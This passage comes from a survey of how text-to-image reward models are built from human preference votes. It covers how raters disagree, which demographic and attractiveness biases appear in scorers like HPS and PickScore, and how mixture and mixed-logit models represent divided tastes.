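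PIGBench is much smaller. Lee, Heo and Lee (2025) built it for *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, starting from short, open-ended prompts. A language model expanded each prompt into four versions that differed in style and content, and an image generator produced one image for each version. Participants ranked the four images from best to worst, which gives six pairwise comparisons per set. The benchmark has 100 sets and 75 user records. Each record contains rankings of 5 to 15 sets, so on average between 4 and 11 people ranked each set.

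PIGBench can't show how common disagreement is, because Lee and colleagues removed sets of images that they thought unlikely to divide people. That was reasonable because they wanted to test PIGReward, a personalized reward model. The four images in each set also differ in what they show, so a ranking can reflect a preference for a subject as well as for a style.

| Dataset | Do several people judge the same images? | Can choices be grouped by person? |
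|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Only in the check on 778 pairs | No |
| Pick-a-Pic | Only in the test with experts | Yes |
| MPS | Yes, three per pair, but only the average is kept | No |
| PAMELA | Yes, about 15 per image | Yes |
| PIGBench | Yes, a few per set | Yes |

As far as their published designs show, none of these datasets has the same person judge the same pair twice. When two people choose differently, the data therefore can't directly show whether they have stable differences in taste or are just inconsistent. PAMELA allows an indirect check, since a real difference in taste should recur across a person's 365 ratings. For example, someone who likes dark, moody images should rate them highly in both halves of their ratings.

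### Perceived harm across demographic groups

The most detailed evidence on how groups differ concerns safety. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) collected DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people from the United States and the United Kingdom judged how harmful generated images were. The researchers recruited equal numbers from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three generations and five ethnic categories. The dataset has 1,000 images, each with its prompt and 20 to 30 or more ratings. Raters used a five-point scale to say how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it.

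Overall reliability, corrected for chance, was only 0.24. But the researchers had chosen images for DIVE that were likely to cause disagreement, so reliability would probably be higher on ordinary images. The images came from a collection that people had submitted as unsafe and that five raters trained in safety policy had then checked. The submitter and all five raters agreed that the image was unsafe for 44% of the original collection, but for only 6% of the images in DIVE.

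Differences between large groups were small. A randomly chosen woman rated harm to herself higher than a randomly chosen man rated harm to himself with probability 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and at most 0.503 between generations. All three differences are statistically significant, but with almost 32,000 responses, even a tiny difference can be. When people rated harm to others, the probabilities for gender and ethnicity fell to 0.52 and 0.53.

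Rastogi and colleagues also compared agreement within each group to agreement between its members and everyone else. Both figures in this table are corrected for chance:

| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| White raters | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Black raters aged 18 to 27 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
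| East Asian raters aged 44 and over | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Nearly all of the variation is within the broad groups rather than between them. Women disagree with each other 75% as much as they would if everyone answered at random, and with men 76% as much. The clearest exception is young Black raters, who agree noticeably more with each other than with other raters. Older East Asian raters agree less with each other than with outsiders, perhaps because this category also includes Middle Eastern raters.

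Groups that differ little on average can still reach different verdicts on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety panels by repeatedly drawing five responses from one group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images in the category for bias and stereotypes, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each tended to flag 24 to 28 that the panel drawn from everyone else passed as safe. A developer who recruits only five raters per image could easily miss these.

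DIVE measures perceived harm, not beauty. A person can find an image both attractive and offensive, and people who agree about stereotypes may disagree about colour. Age hardly mattered in DIVE, but when Maerten and colleagues used their predictor to steer images towards younger people's ratings, the images became more saturated. That result comes from a model's predictions rather than a direct survey, so it is only weak evidence that age matters more for beauty than for harm.

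### Do annotation rules hide differences in taste?

Chen and colleagues argue that existing datasets may make people's tastes look more alike than they are, because developers impose strict rubrics and monitor annotators' performance, and because a small fraction of users contributes a disproportionate amount of the data. They raised this after finding that a version of their model that assumes everyone has the same taste already outperformed existing scorers on Pick-a-Pic.

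ImageReward fits the first two reasons well. Applicants studied a rulebook and took a test, and Xu and colleagues rejected those who agreed too little with the researchers and the other annotators. Inspectors then checked every annotation and gave invalid ones to someone else to relabel. The rulebook also settled questions that people might answer differently. Under its rules, realism and harmlessness usually matter more than following the prompt, so a person who cares most about the prompt had to vote against their own priorities. Even the test set came from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

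Strict rules can remove stable differences in annotators' priorities without making close calls any easier, so the low agreement of 65.3% doesn't necessarily contradict the argument. ImageReward's annotators could have much the same taste and still disagree about a third of the time, if most of the remaining disagreement comes from inconsistent judgments.

DIVE allows a rough comparison between raters trained to apply a policy and demographically diverse raters without that training. In the bias category, the policy-trained raters missed many images that the diverse raters found harmful. Training might explain this, but so might the policy-trained raters' backgrounds, which Rastogi and colleagues had no information about.

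The argument about rubrics is weaker for Pick-a-Pic, because its users chose for themselves and were judging images they wanted. Kirstain and colleagues banned people for voting unreasonably fast or running several copies of the application at once, which has little to do with taste. They also banned users for generating sexual content, which excluded one kind of preference. The users came from Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, so they were probably more enthusiastic about image generation than the general public.

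Very active users could still distort the data. If a tenth of the users cast half of the votes, each of them counts nine times as much as any other user, and a pooled score mostly reflects their tastes. The researchers originally limited each user to 1,000 interactions, but they raised the limit from time to time, and it only partly prevented this. The test set doesn't have this problem, because each of its 500 prompts comes from a different user. PickScore still matched 70.5% of those users' choices, which suggests that whatever it learned from the most active users applies to many others.

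### The case for shared taste

The datasets may look uniform because people's tastes are similar. If so, we would expect Chen and colleagues' result with a single taste, but they don't test the two explanations against each other.

Xu and colleagues' agreement check gives some support to shared taste. A single annotator agreed with a researcher 65.3% of the time, while the majority choice of several annotators did so 73.4% of the time. Combining votes helps only if the annotators, despite their individual differences, have something in common with the researchers. Here that might be the rulebook the researchers wrote rather than taste. In the same check, individual annotators agreed with their own majority only 53.9% of the time, less than they agreed with each other, which is hard to explain. Ties might be responsible, but the figure is a reason not to rely heavily on the 73.4%.

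PAMELA provides better evidence, because its raters had no rules for weighing one quality against another. Maerten and colleagues made images tailored to six of its raters and had the same six people compare them without knowing how each was made. Images tailored to the person judging them had an Elo score of 1065, those tailored to another participant scored 1038, and the originals scored 1016. At these scores, people would choose an image tailored to themselves over the original about 57% of the time, and one tailored to somebody else about 53% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement, 22 of 49 points, therefore also appeared when images were tailored to someone else. With only six people and 18 prompts, that proportion is uncertain, but both shared and personal taste seem to matter.

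Some of the agreement in older datasets is about faults rather than style. ImageReward's annotators reported a body problem, such as a distorted or extra limb, in 21% of the images. People with very different tastes will mostly reject such an image, so their tastes look more alike than they would if they were comparing two well-drawn images. As generators make fewer mistakes, people will probably base more of their choices on style, and they may agree less.

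However, people still share some tastes when images have no obvious faults. On PAMELA's images, HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, correctly ordered 64% of individual users' pairs. The personalized predictor, which had 15 example ratings from each new user, reached 66%. The small gain could mean that people's tastes are mostly alike, or that 15 ratings are too few to learn how a person differs from the average. Asking some of PAMELA's raters to score the same images again after a few weeks would help decide between these explanations, because it would show how much of the remaining error comes from raters' inconsistency, which no predictor could remove.

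## What single-score image reward models favour

People may share a liking for certain faces or styles, so a population reward model trained on their votes can score an image partly on who is in it. Researchers can check a scorer for this in two ways.

### Two tests of a scorer

The counterfactual test holds the prompt fixed, changes one attribute of the image and compares the scores. For the prompt "a photo of a doctor", one might score many pairs of images that differ only in whether the doctor is a man or a woman, and average the gaps:

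$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[r(x_i^{\text{man}},c) - r(x_i^{\text{woman}},c)\Big]$$

The prompt must not mention the attribute being tested, because a picture of a woman should score higher when the prompt asks for a female doctor. Reward models use different scales, so researchers usually divide the scores by their standard deviation. Two images rarely differ in only one respect. Changing the person's gender often also adds earrings or a beard, or changes the background.

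The optimisation test maximises the score and records what else changes. Recent studies often use ReNO, which keeps the generator fixed and adjusts its starting noise step by step to raise the reward. This test can detect small biases in the score, because the optimiser exploits any feature that raises it. But the generator's own tendencies also affect the final image. Minimising the score as well helps to separate the two effects. A drift towards the generator's usual output should appear whether the score is maximised or minimised, while a drift caused by the score should stop or reverse when the score is minimised.

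### Scores for matched pictures of people

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, ran both tests on widely used scorers. For the counterfactual test they took three collections of matched images, some showing only faces and others showing people at work. They scored them against prompts that named an occupation or a trait, and fitted a regression for each scorer, collection and prompt:

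$$\text{score} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender})$$

The last three coefficients would be close to zero if a score measured only quality, but many were not. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt asked for a "dishonest" person. These two scorers therefore seem to score White faces higher whatever the prompt. VQAScore, which is the probability a question-answering model assigns to an image matching its text, instead ranked White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones, which looks like a stereotype linking words to faces.

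Gender gaps were largest for occupations. Scores were higher for men in jobs that American labour statistics show are mostly held by men, and higher for women in jobs mostly held by women. However, men also scored higher in a substantial number of majority-female jobs, and the reverse didn't happen. The gaps shrank when the pictures included uniforms and workplaces, presumably because these are better evidence of a person's job than gender is.

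An earlier study, *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), reached different conclusions about race. It examined image scorers because developers use them to fine-tune video generators. The researchers used FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of 42 activities, seven ethnic groups and several gender descriptions. To measure gender preference, they scored the pictures against prompts that named the ethnicity and the activity but not the gender. To measure ethnic preference, they used prompts that referred to the subject only as "a person". They then converted the seven groups' average scores into shares of 100%, so equal treatment would give each group 14.3%.

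| Scorer | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations | White people's share |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, before any preference training | −0.07 | 16.1% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 10.1% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 12.4% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 15.0% |

HPS v2.0 favours men by a large margin. The other two preference scorers slightly favour women, but on average neither differs significantly from CLIP, the encoder both are built on. The preference also varies between ethnic groups. PickScore, for example, favours women by 0.35 among Latino people but men by 0.15 among Indian people.

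Neither version of HPS v2 favours White people in this table, although Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS v2 ranked them highest. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and sets of ethnic groups, any of which could explain the conflict, so it is too early to say that HPS v2 favours White people in general. The finding that version 2.0 favours men doesn't carry over to 2.1, which has different, unpublished training data.

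### What changes when the score is maximised

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran ReNO on three fast generators. On prompts that described a man or woman doing something ordinary, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as not safe for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The classifier's mildest category was enough for a flag, so not all of these images were explicit. But the proportion of the visible person that was bare skin also rose more for women, 2.3 times as much as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the scorers they tested.

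To test the effect on race, the researchers searched for starting noise that produced a chosen race and gender from a prompt that named only an occupation, such as an Asian woman when the prompt asked for a doctor. They did this for 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, and then maximised each score. Of the images that began as non-White, 89% became White with HPS v2, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images that began as White overwhelmingly stayed White. Some images also changed gender, and with ImageReward more than 39% of the images of women became images of men.

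The generator's habits could explain part of this. Generators rarely produce such varied people from neutral prompts, so the researchers had to search for noise that did, and almost any change to it might bring back the usual White doctor. However, when they minimised the scores instead, the non-White images mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the scores do contribute. The percentages don't reliably show which scorer is more biased, because ReNO's default settings multiply HPS by 5 and CLIP by 0.01, and these weights may not give the two scores equal influence. The race labels also depended on CLIP, one of the scorers being tested, because its encoder was used to compare each image with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

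Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator to optimise one scorer at a time. Their prompts named an ethnicity but no gender. The original generator showed men in 90% of the videos. That rose to 96% with HPS v2.0, but fell to 69% with PickScore and 61% with HPS v2.1. Each change was in the direction expected from the counterfactual test, but the sizes didn't match. HPS v2.1 favoured women by only a tenth of a standard deviation in that test, yet the share of videos showing men fell by 29 percentage points, so a small gap in a counterfactual test doesn't prove that a scorer is safe to optimise.

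### Attractive faces score higher

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that all the faces were computer-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and afterwards everyone rated how attractive each face was.

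The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, which removes differences between real and generated images. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether they ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006) or by quality (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). These p-values are evidence that the effect exists, but they don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their rankings.

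To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the researchers replayed the participants' choices as matches between a team of generated faces and a team of real ones. When the generated faces had high attractiveness ratings and the real faces had low ones, the generated team finished about 124 Elo points ahead, which means it won about two thirds of the matches. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 Elo points, but the attractiveness gap was also much smaller (10 points on a 100-point scale, against 34).

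A straight line through these two results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. This crude estimate suggests that participants saw little difference in quality between the two kinds of image, so attractiveness may have decided near-ties more than it overruled visible faults. Mannering and colleagues call the simulation a constructed scenario, and it can't show how far any existing leaderboard is wrong. Real leaderboards also include many prompts without faces.

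The researchers then tested the scorers with 16,000 edited portraits. They took 100 celebrity photographs and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken, one at a time, 40 labelled attributes such as "young", "chubby" or "attractive". The table gives the correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
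|---|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 | 1st |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th |

Attractiveness wasn't among the five strongest attributes for two comparison scorers, CLIP and the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. Edits can change more than intended, so the researchers also ran HPSv3 on unedited photographs from two collections with attractiveness labels. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness was 0.35 in both. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in scores, a noticeable share for something unrelated to image quality.

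Optimisation can override an explicit request. For the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α made faces with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of ReNO with HPS v2.1, the average was 0.87. In a smaller run with 300 images, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 from female to male, and nearly all those that changed age group became younger. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite gender drift with ImageReward, but their prompts described people at work, which brings in occupational stereotypes.

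Reward models can also favour certain styles. For the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) asked for deliberately ugly or low-quality images, as an artist might for critical purposes. Reward models gave these images low scores even when the images matched the prompt perfectly.

### Biased pictures and unrepresentative voters

These results concern what is in the picture. It is tempting to conclude that the voters were an unusual group whose tastes other people don't share, but that is a separate claim. A little notation keeps the two apart. Suppose that changing one attribute of an image, and nothing else, raises person $u$'s liking for it by $b + d_u$. Here $b$ is the average effect among everyone who will use the generator, and $d_u$ is that person's deviation from the average. Ignoring the distortions that come from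 pooling votes, a scorer's gap is then roughly

$$\Delta \approx b + \bar{d}_{\text{voters}} + e$$

where $\bar{d}_{\text{voters}}$ is the average deviation among the people who voted, and $e$ is whatever the encoder and the choice of images add. The counterfactual test measures $\Delta$. The claim about unusual voters is that $\bar{d}_{\text{voters}}$ isn't zero.

Even perfectly representative voters can produce a large gap if most people share the same bias. A scorer can also pass the test when voters have equal and opposite preferences, because these cancel out.

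Abdel Magid and colleagues measured only scorers and the effects of optimising for them. Mannering and colleagues studied people, but tested for a tendency participants share, not for differences between them. The votes that Cai and colleagues analysed don't include the voters' gender or ethnicity. None of the three studies can therefore show that a scorer's bias comes from an unrepresentative group of voters.

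Other research, which didn't train scorers, provides evidence that voters differ. Rastogi and colleagues measured group differences in perceived harm, and *Just a strange pic* (2025) reports that women's harm ratings of generated images differed significantly from men's. The difference was small, and it hardly changed when the researchers left out 350 images with sexual or gender-related content. So even when men and women judge an image differently, the reason need not be that it shows a woman. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), people from several countries rated how well images matched their prompts. Men's ratings averaged 0.74 and women's 0.72. The youngest and oldest age groups differed by 0.07, compared with 0.01 for random groups. But neither harm nor a match with the prompt is the same as taste.

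Ma and colleagues report that 56% of HPSv3's annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and they present this as an advantage for capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". HPSv3 scores younger faces higher, which is consistent with young annotators favouring young faces. But we can't tell from the annotators' ages alone whether older annotators would have voted differently.

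Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) come closest to connecting a scorer's taste with its origins in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. They audited the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which rates an image's beauty without seeing the prompt, and described its taste as "imperial, realist, and male". They then used public records to trace its development and found similar biases there. The two findings are consistent, but documents can't show how the scores would have changed with other voters, and the study doesn't establish why LAION's founder chose the datasets he did.

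A direct test would first have people of known age, gender and background vote on the matched pairs that researchers use to test scorers. Their votes would show whether groups differ on the attributes those pairs test. Researchers would then train a separate scorer on each group's votes, using the same encoder and images, and compare the score gaps.

Cai and colleagues in effect tested the second step with artificial voters. They made 2.94 million pairs in which a man and a woman of the same ethnicity did the same thing. They then trained one scorer on labels that always favoured the man and another on labels that always favoured the woman. The first had a gap of +1.53 standard deviations and the second −0.74. Votes can therefore determine the direction of a scorer's gender bias, at least when they are unanimous, though real voters are much less consistent.

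### Encoders, images and instructions

The term $e$ could be large. Part of it comes from the encoder, which learns associations from captioned images before preference training begins. Comparing a scorer with its original encoder gives an idea of how much preference training added. For attractiveness, the training seems to matter most. CLIP shows no special link with attractiveness, but PickScore and HPS v2.1, which were built from CLIP, do. HPSv3 has the same bias despite using an entirely different encoder, so the encoder is an even less likely cause. The large male advantage in HPS v2.0 is also absent from CLIP.

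Occupational stereotypes fit what an encoder would learn from captions. Even without training on preference votes, CLIP also turned some non-White people White and some women into men. Preference votes may have strengthened these tendencies, but they can't be the only cause.

The images in the comparisons are another possible source. If a generator draws White faces with fewer faults, a voter who cares only about quality will choose more White faces, and a scorer trained on those votes can learn to favour White faces as well as quality. Cai and colleagues found that White people made up 43% of the ethnic preferences they counted in HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2.0, and 40% in Pick-a-Pic. They present this as a strong preference for White people, but the shares mean little without knowing how often White people appeared in the images on offer. If that was also about 40%, the voters had no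 preference.

The gender comparison is better because it uses only pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other. Voters favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2, and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. The HPDv2 result suggests a real lean towards men, which HPS v2.0 may have learned. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence, since tossing a coin for each of the 18 activities would give a split at least that uneven about half the time.

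Annotators' instructions may also affect what a scorer favours. Of the five preference scorers, ImageReward has the weakest link with attractiveness, and its annotators' instructions said the least about personal taste. When a language model wrote a specific caption for each edited portrait, the link disappeared for ImageReward but not for the others. ImageReward also differs from the others in its encoder and images, so this comparison alone is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the effect of wording in the user study.

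### Would other voters or personal rewards help?

More varied voters would bring $\bar{d}_{\text{voters}}$ closer to zero. A person-specific reward would replace it with the user's own deviation, $d_u$. Neither changes $b$. If people of every age and background choose the more attractive face 70% of the time, any mix of voters will too, and a reward fitted to each person will learn the same bias.

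Attractiveness is probably such a case. Psychologists have long known that people credit attractive faces with other good qualities, and the participants in the ranking study did so on average, though some may not have. The more promising remedies act on the votes or the score directly. Asking about quality instead of aesthetic preference reduces the bias at its source, without eliminating it. Mannering and colleagues also corrected finished scores. They replaced each score $S$ with $\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$, where $A$ is the face's predicted attractiveness, and chose the two coefficients to minimise

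$$\|S-\hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A;\hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. On images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction cut HPSv3's correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09, and it reduced the correlation for all 20 combinations of scorer and generator tested. The correction depends on a predictor with its own biases, and it is meant for prompts that don't ask for an attractive face.

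Using more varied voters or personal rewards would not reliably remove biases that come from the encoder. Personalized scorers also build on encoders trained on captioned images, so a user who has never expressed a view on what doctors look like may still get the encoder's stereotype. The results with artificial labels show that votes on matched pairs could correct it, but ordinary comparisons contain few such pairs. If the bias comes from generators that draw some groups badly, the comparisons need better images of those groups, regardless of who votes.

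The sexualised images that PickScore encourages are perhaps the best candidate for a taste that many people don't share, because Pick-a-Pic's users judged pictures they had requested themselves. If so, a personal reward would spare users who dislike such images but give more of them to users who like them. The objection to undressing women in response to an ordinary prompt doesn't depend on whether the viewer enjoys the result.

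## Modelling divided opinion without knowing who voted

When two groups of voters want different images, developers can give each group its own reward if they know who belongs to which group. Most image datasets don't record group membership, so several methods try to infer differences in taste from the votes alone.

### A separate reward for each known group

Write $g$ for the voter's group. The model is then

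$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c, g) = \sigma\big(r_g(x_1,c) - r_g(x_2,c)\big)$$

Each $r_g$ is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward trained only on group $g$'s votes. This is the model that predicts 90% of the choices correctly in the 60/40 example.

Training a separate reward for each group leaves less data for each one. If a developer has 90,000 votes spread evenly over 30 demographic groups like those in DIVE, each reward has 3,000 votes to learn from, and the random error in its vote shares is about 5.5 times as large as in a pooled estimate. A design that needs less data trains one network on all the votes and gives it the group as an extra input, so that it learns only once what the groups have in common. Maerten and colleagues condition their predictor on demographic profiles in this way. They conclude that saturated colour is not an objective standard of quality, and that population rewards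 overfit to the tastes of dominant annotator groups. The second conclusion is harder to establish from their predictions, which don't show who those dominant annotators were.

Grouping voters by a recorded trait can also miss most of the variation in their tastes. Suppose half of the voters are women, and that group A, which likes the warm image, makes up 65% of the women and 55% of the men. Women then pick the warm image 62% of the time and men 54%. Separate rewards for women and men score the warm image higher than the other by 0.49 and 0.16, respectively. They therefore predict the same choice for every voter as the pooled score does, and are still right 58% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that even people who match on every recorded trait can disagree sharply. Finer groups would help, but each would again have too little data.

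### Mixtures of unknown types

A mixture model does without labels. It assumes that the population contains $K$ types of taste, that type $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the voters, and that nobody knows in advance which person has which type:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(x_1,c) - r_k(x_2,c)\big)$$

With two types, shares of 60% and 40%, and gaps of 2.2 and −2.2, this gives the same 58% as before. It also gives the 58% and 60% for the third, even warmer image, which no single set of scores could match.

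The usual way to estimate such a model is expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing people's types and refitting the rewards:

1. Start with rough guesses for the shares and the $K$ rewards.
2. For each person $u$, compute the probability that they belong to each type, given all of their votes. Write $d_{k,t}$ for type $k$'s score gap in favour of the image that the person chose in comparison $t$. Then

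$$\gamma_{uk} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_t \sigma(d_{k,t})}{\sum_j \pi_j \prod_t \sigma(d_{j,t})}$$

3. Set each share $\pi_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{uk}$ over all people.
4. Refit each reward $r_k$ to all the votes, counting person $u$'s votes with weight $\gamma_{uk}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the initial guesses, so researchers usually try several.

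In the 60/40 example, step 2 gives someone who picks the warm image once a probability of $0.54/0.58$, or 93%, of belonging to group A. If they also pick the warmer image in a second, equivalent pair, the probability rises to 99%. If they pick one warm and one cool image, it returns to 60% because the two votes cancel out.

The procedure requires data on which votes came from the same person. If every vote is anonymous, each one gets its own hidden type. For a single pair of images, the algorithm then stops at any mixture that predicts 58%, because another round of guessing and refitting leaves the numbers unchanged. In one such mixture, 60% of voters pick the warm image with probability 90% and the other 40% pick it with probability 10%. In another, half the voters pick it 80% of the time and the other half 36% of the time.

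Recovering the types is possible in principle when users are identified. *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes a method that summarises each user by how often they preferred each item minus how often they rejected it. The method then groups users with similar summaries and fits a Bradley-Terry model to each group. If the types are equally large and there are more users than items, its guarantee requires a number of comparisons per user that grows roughly with the square of the number of types. But the method assumes that users choose from one fixed list of items, such as films. Pick-a-Pic's users rarely judge the same images, so a version for images would have to group users by the features they like.

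The same idea works without a separate reward model. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes procedures that infer the types and fine-tune a generator for each. It compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner one.

### Mixed logit: a continuous range of tastes

People's tastes may not fall into a few types. Economists who study choices between, say, the bus and the car have long used a model called mixed logit, in which every person has their own weights. Let $f(x,c)$ be a list of an image's measured attributes, such as warmth and realism, and $w$ a person's weights on them. The analyst doesn't know anyone's $w$, but assumes that the weights follow some distribution $\rho$ in the population:

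$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \int \sigma\big(w \cdot [f(x_1,c) - f(x_2,c)]\big)\, \rho(w)\, dw$$

For most distributions this integral has no simple solution, so the computer approximates it by simulation. It draws many weights from $\rho$, computes the choice probability for each and takes the average. Suppose the two images differ only in warmth, by one unit. If four draws give weights of −2, 0, 1 and 3, the probabilities of picking the warmer image are 12%, 50%, 73% and 95%, and the average is 58%. The computer then adjusts the mean and spread of $\rho$ until the simulated probabilities fit the votes as well as possible. When one person has voted several times, each draw applies to all of that person's votes together.

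McFadden and Train proved in 2000 that mixed logit can approximate, as closely as one likes, any model in which people choose the option with the most utility for them and utility is partly random. Vij and Krueger (2017) point out in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* that the theorem doesn't help in finding the right distribution. A normal distribution has a single peak, so for groups A and B it would place many people near zero, where there are hardly any. A lognormal distribution allows only positive weights, so it can't represent people who dislike warmth.

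One alternative is a finite mixture with many types, which can take any shape. Economists usually estimate three or four types, and Vij and Krueger knew of no ordinary model with more than thirty. If the analyst fixes the possible weights on a grid and estimates only the shares, the model can have far more types. One earlier study handled 233,280 grid points in 31 minutes, but its results depended on where the analyst had placed the points. Vij and Krueger used expectation-maximisation to estimate the positions as well, and on travel data their model predicted new choices better than continuous distributions did. In *Logic-Logit*, Zhang, Ren and Li (2026) instead add one type at a time, looking for the taste that best accounts for choices the current mixture predicts badly. Neither study used images.

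### MixDPO: different strengths, one direction

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring mixed logit to the fine-tuning of language models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a generator on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO measures how much more likely the model has become to produce the preferred response than it was before training, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response, and calls the difference $\Delta$. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where the fixed number $\beta$ sets how strongly choices respond to that difference. MixDPO lets $\beta$ vary:

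$$L = -\log\, \mathbb{E}_{\beta \sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta)\big]$$

Training estimates the distribution $p(\beta)$ along with the language model. Imai and colleagues tried a lognormal distribution, which they simulated with 16 draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which they derived an exact formula. These added 2% and 10% to the computing time, respectively.

All of their data are text. PRISM contains the judgements of more than 1,500 people on chatbot conversations, many about values or controversial subjects. Community Alignment covers several cultures, but the researchers used only its English part. Anthropic HH concerns helpful and harmless answers. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before preference training.

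| Dataset and language model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

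Five of the differences from DPO are statistically significant. Three are gains, all with Pythia (both versions on PRISM, and gamma on Community Alignment), and two are large losses for the gamma version on Anthropic HH. Those losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that MixDPO falls back to ordinary DPO when people mostly agree, since the two should then score about the same. Part of the gain elsewhere may come from a better average $\beta$, because $\beta$ was fixed at 0.1 in DPO but adjustable in MixDPO.

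A more basic limit for divided judgements is that both distributions allow only positive values of $\beta$, so if $\Delta$ favours the warm image, every voter must prefer it at least slightly. A mixture of strong and weak preferences for the warm image can average 58%, but it can't include anyone from group B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is. The learned spread of $\beta$ is also hard to interpret. It stayed higher on PRISM and Community Alignment than on Anthropic HH, which they read as a measure of heterogeneity. But $\beta$ is drawn separately for each comparison, regardless of who made it, so prompts with closely matched answers could produce the same spread as people with different temperaments.

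### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues do allow opposite preferences. They train a small set of rewards, $r_1$ to $r_k$, with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1. Each reward casts a vote for whichever image it scores higher, and the aim is for these weighted votes to match the annotators' votes. The share of the set that prefers the first image is

$$\hat p(x_1,x_2,c) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x_1,c) > r_j(x_2,c)\big]$$

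where the bold 1 stands for one if the inequality holds and zero otherwise. Let $p^*$ be the true share of annotators who prefer the first image. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the squared difference, averaged over prompts and pairs, is small enough:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

For the warm and cool images, two rewards with weights of 58% and 42% are perfectly calibrated. A single reward that always scores the warm image higher has an error of $0.42^2$, or about 0.18.

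Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ rewards are always enough. They consider $k$ annotators drawn at random, with each one's reward given equal weight. On any pair, the share of this sample that prefers the first image differs from $p^*$ only by sampling error, with variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one sample must do as well as the average over all possible samples, so 25 rewards can bring $\varepsilon$ down to 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however large and varied the population is. The proof doesn't show how to find these rewards. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist, even for a single prompt with exactly known vote shares.

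The paper also shows how to drop extreme rewards without losing much calibration. Minority tastes can survive this step, because a reward counts as an outlier only if it disagrees with random annotators well over twice as often as the best possible reward does. Group B's taste would be kept, for example, because it disagrees with a random annotator 58% of the time on the warm and cool images, compared with 42% for the best reward.

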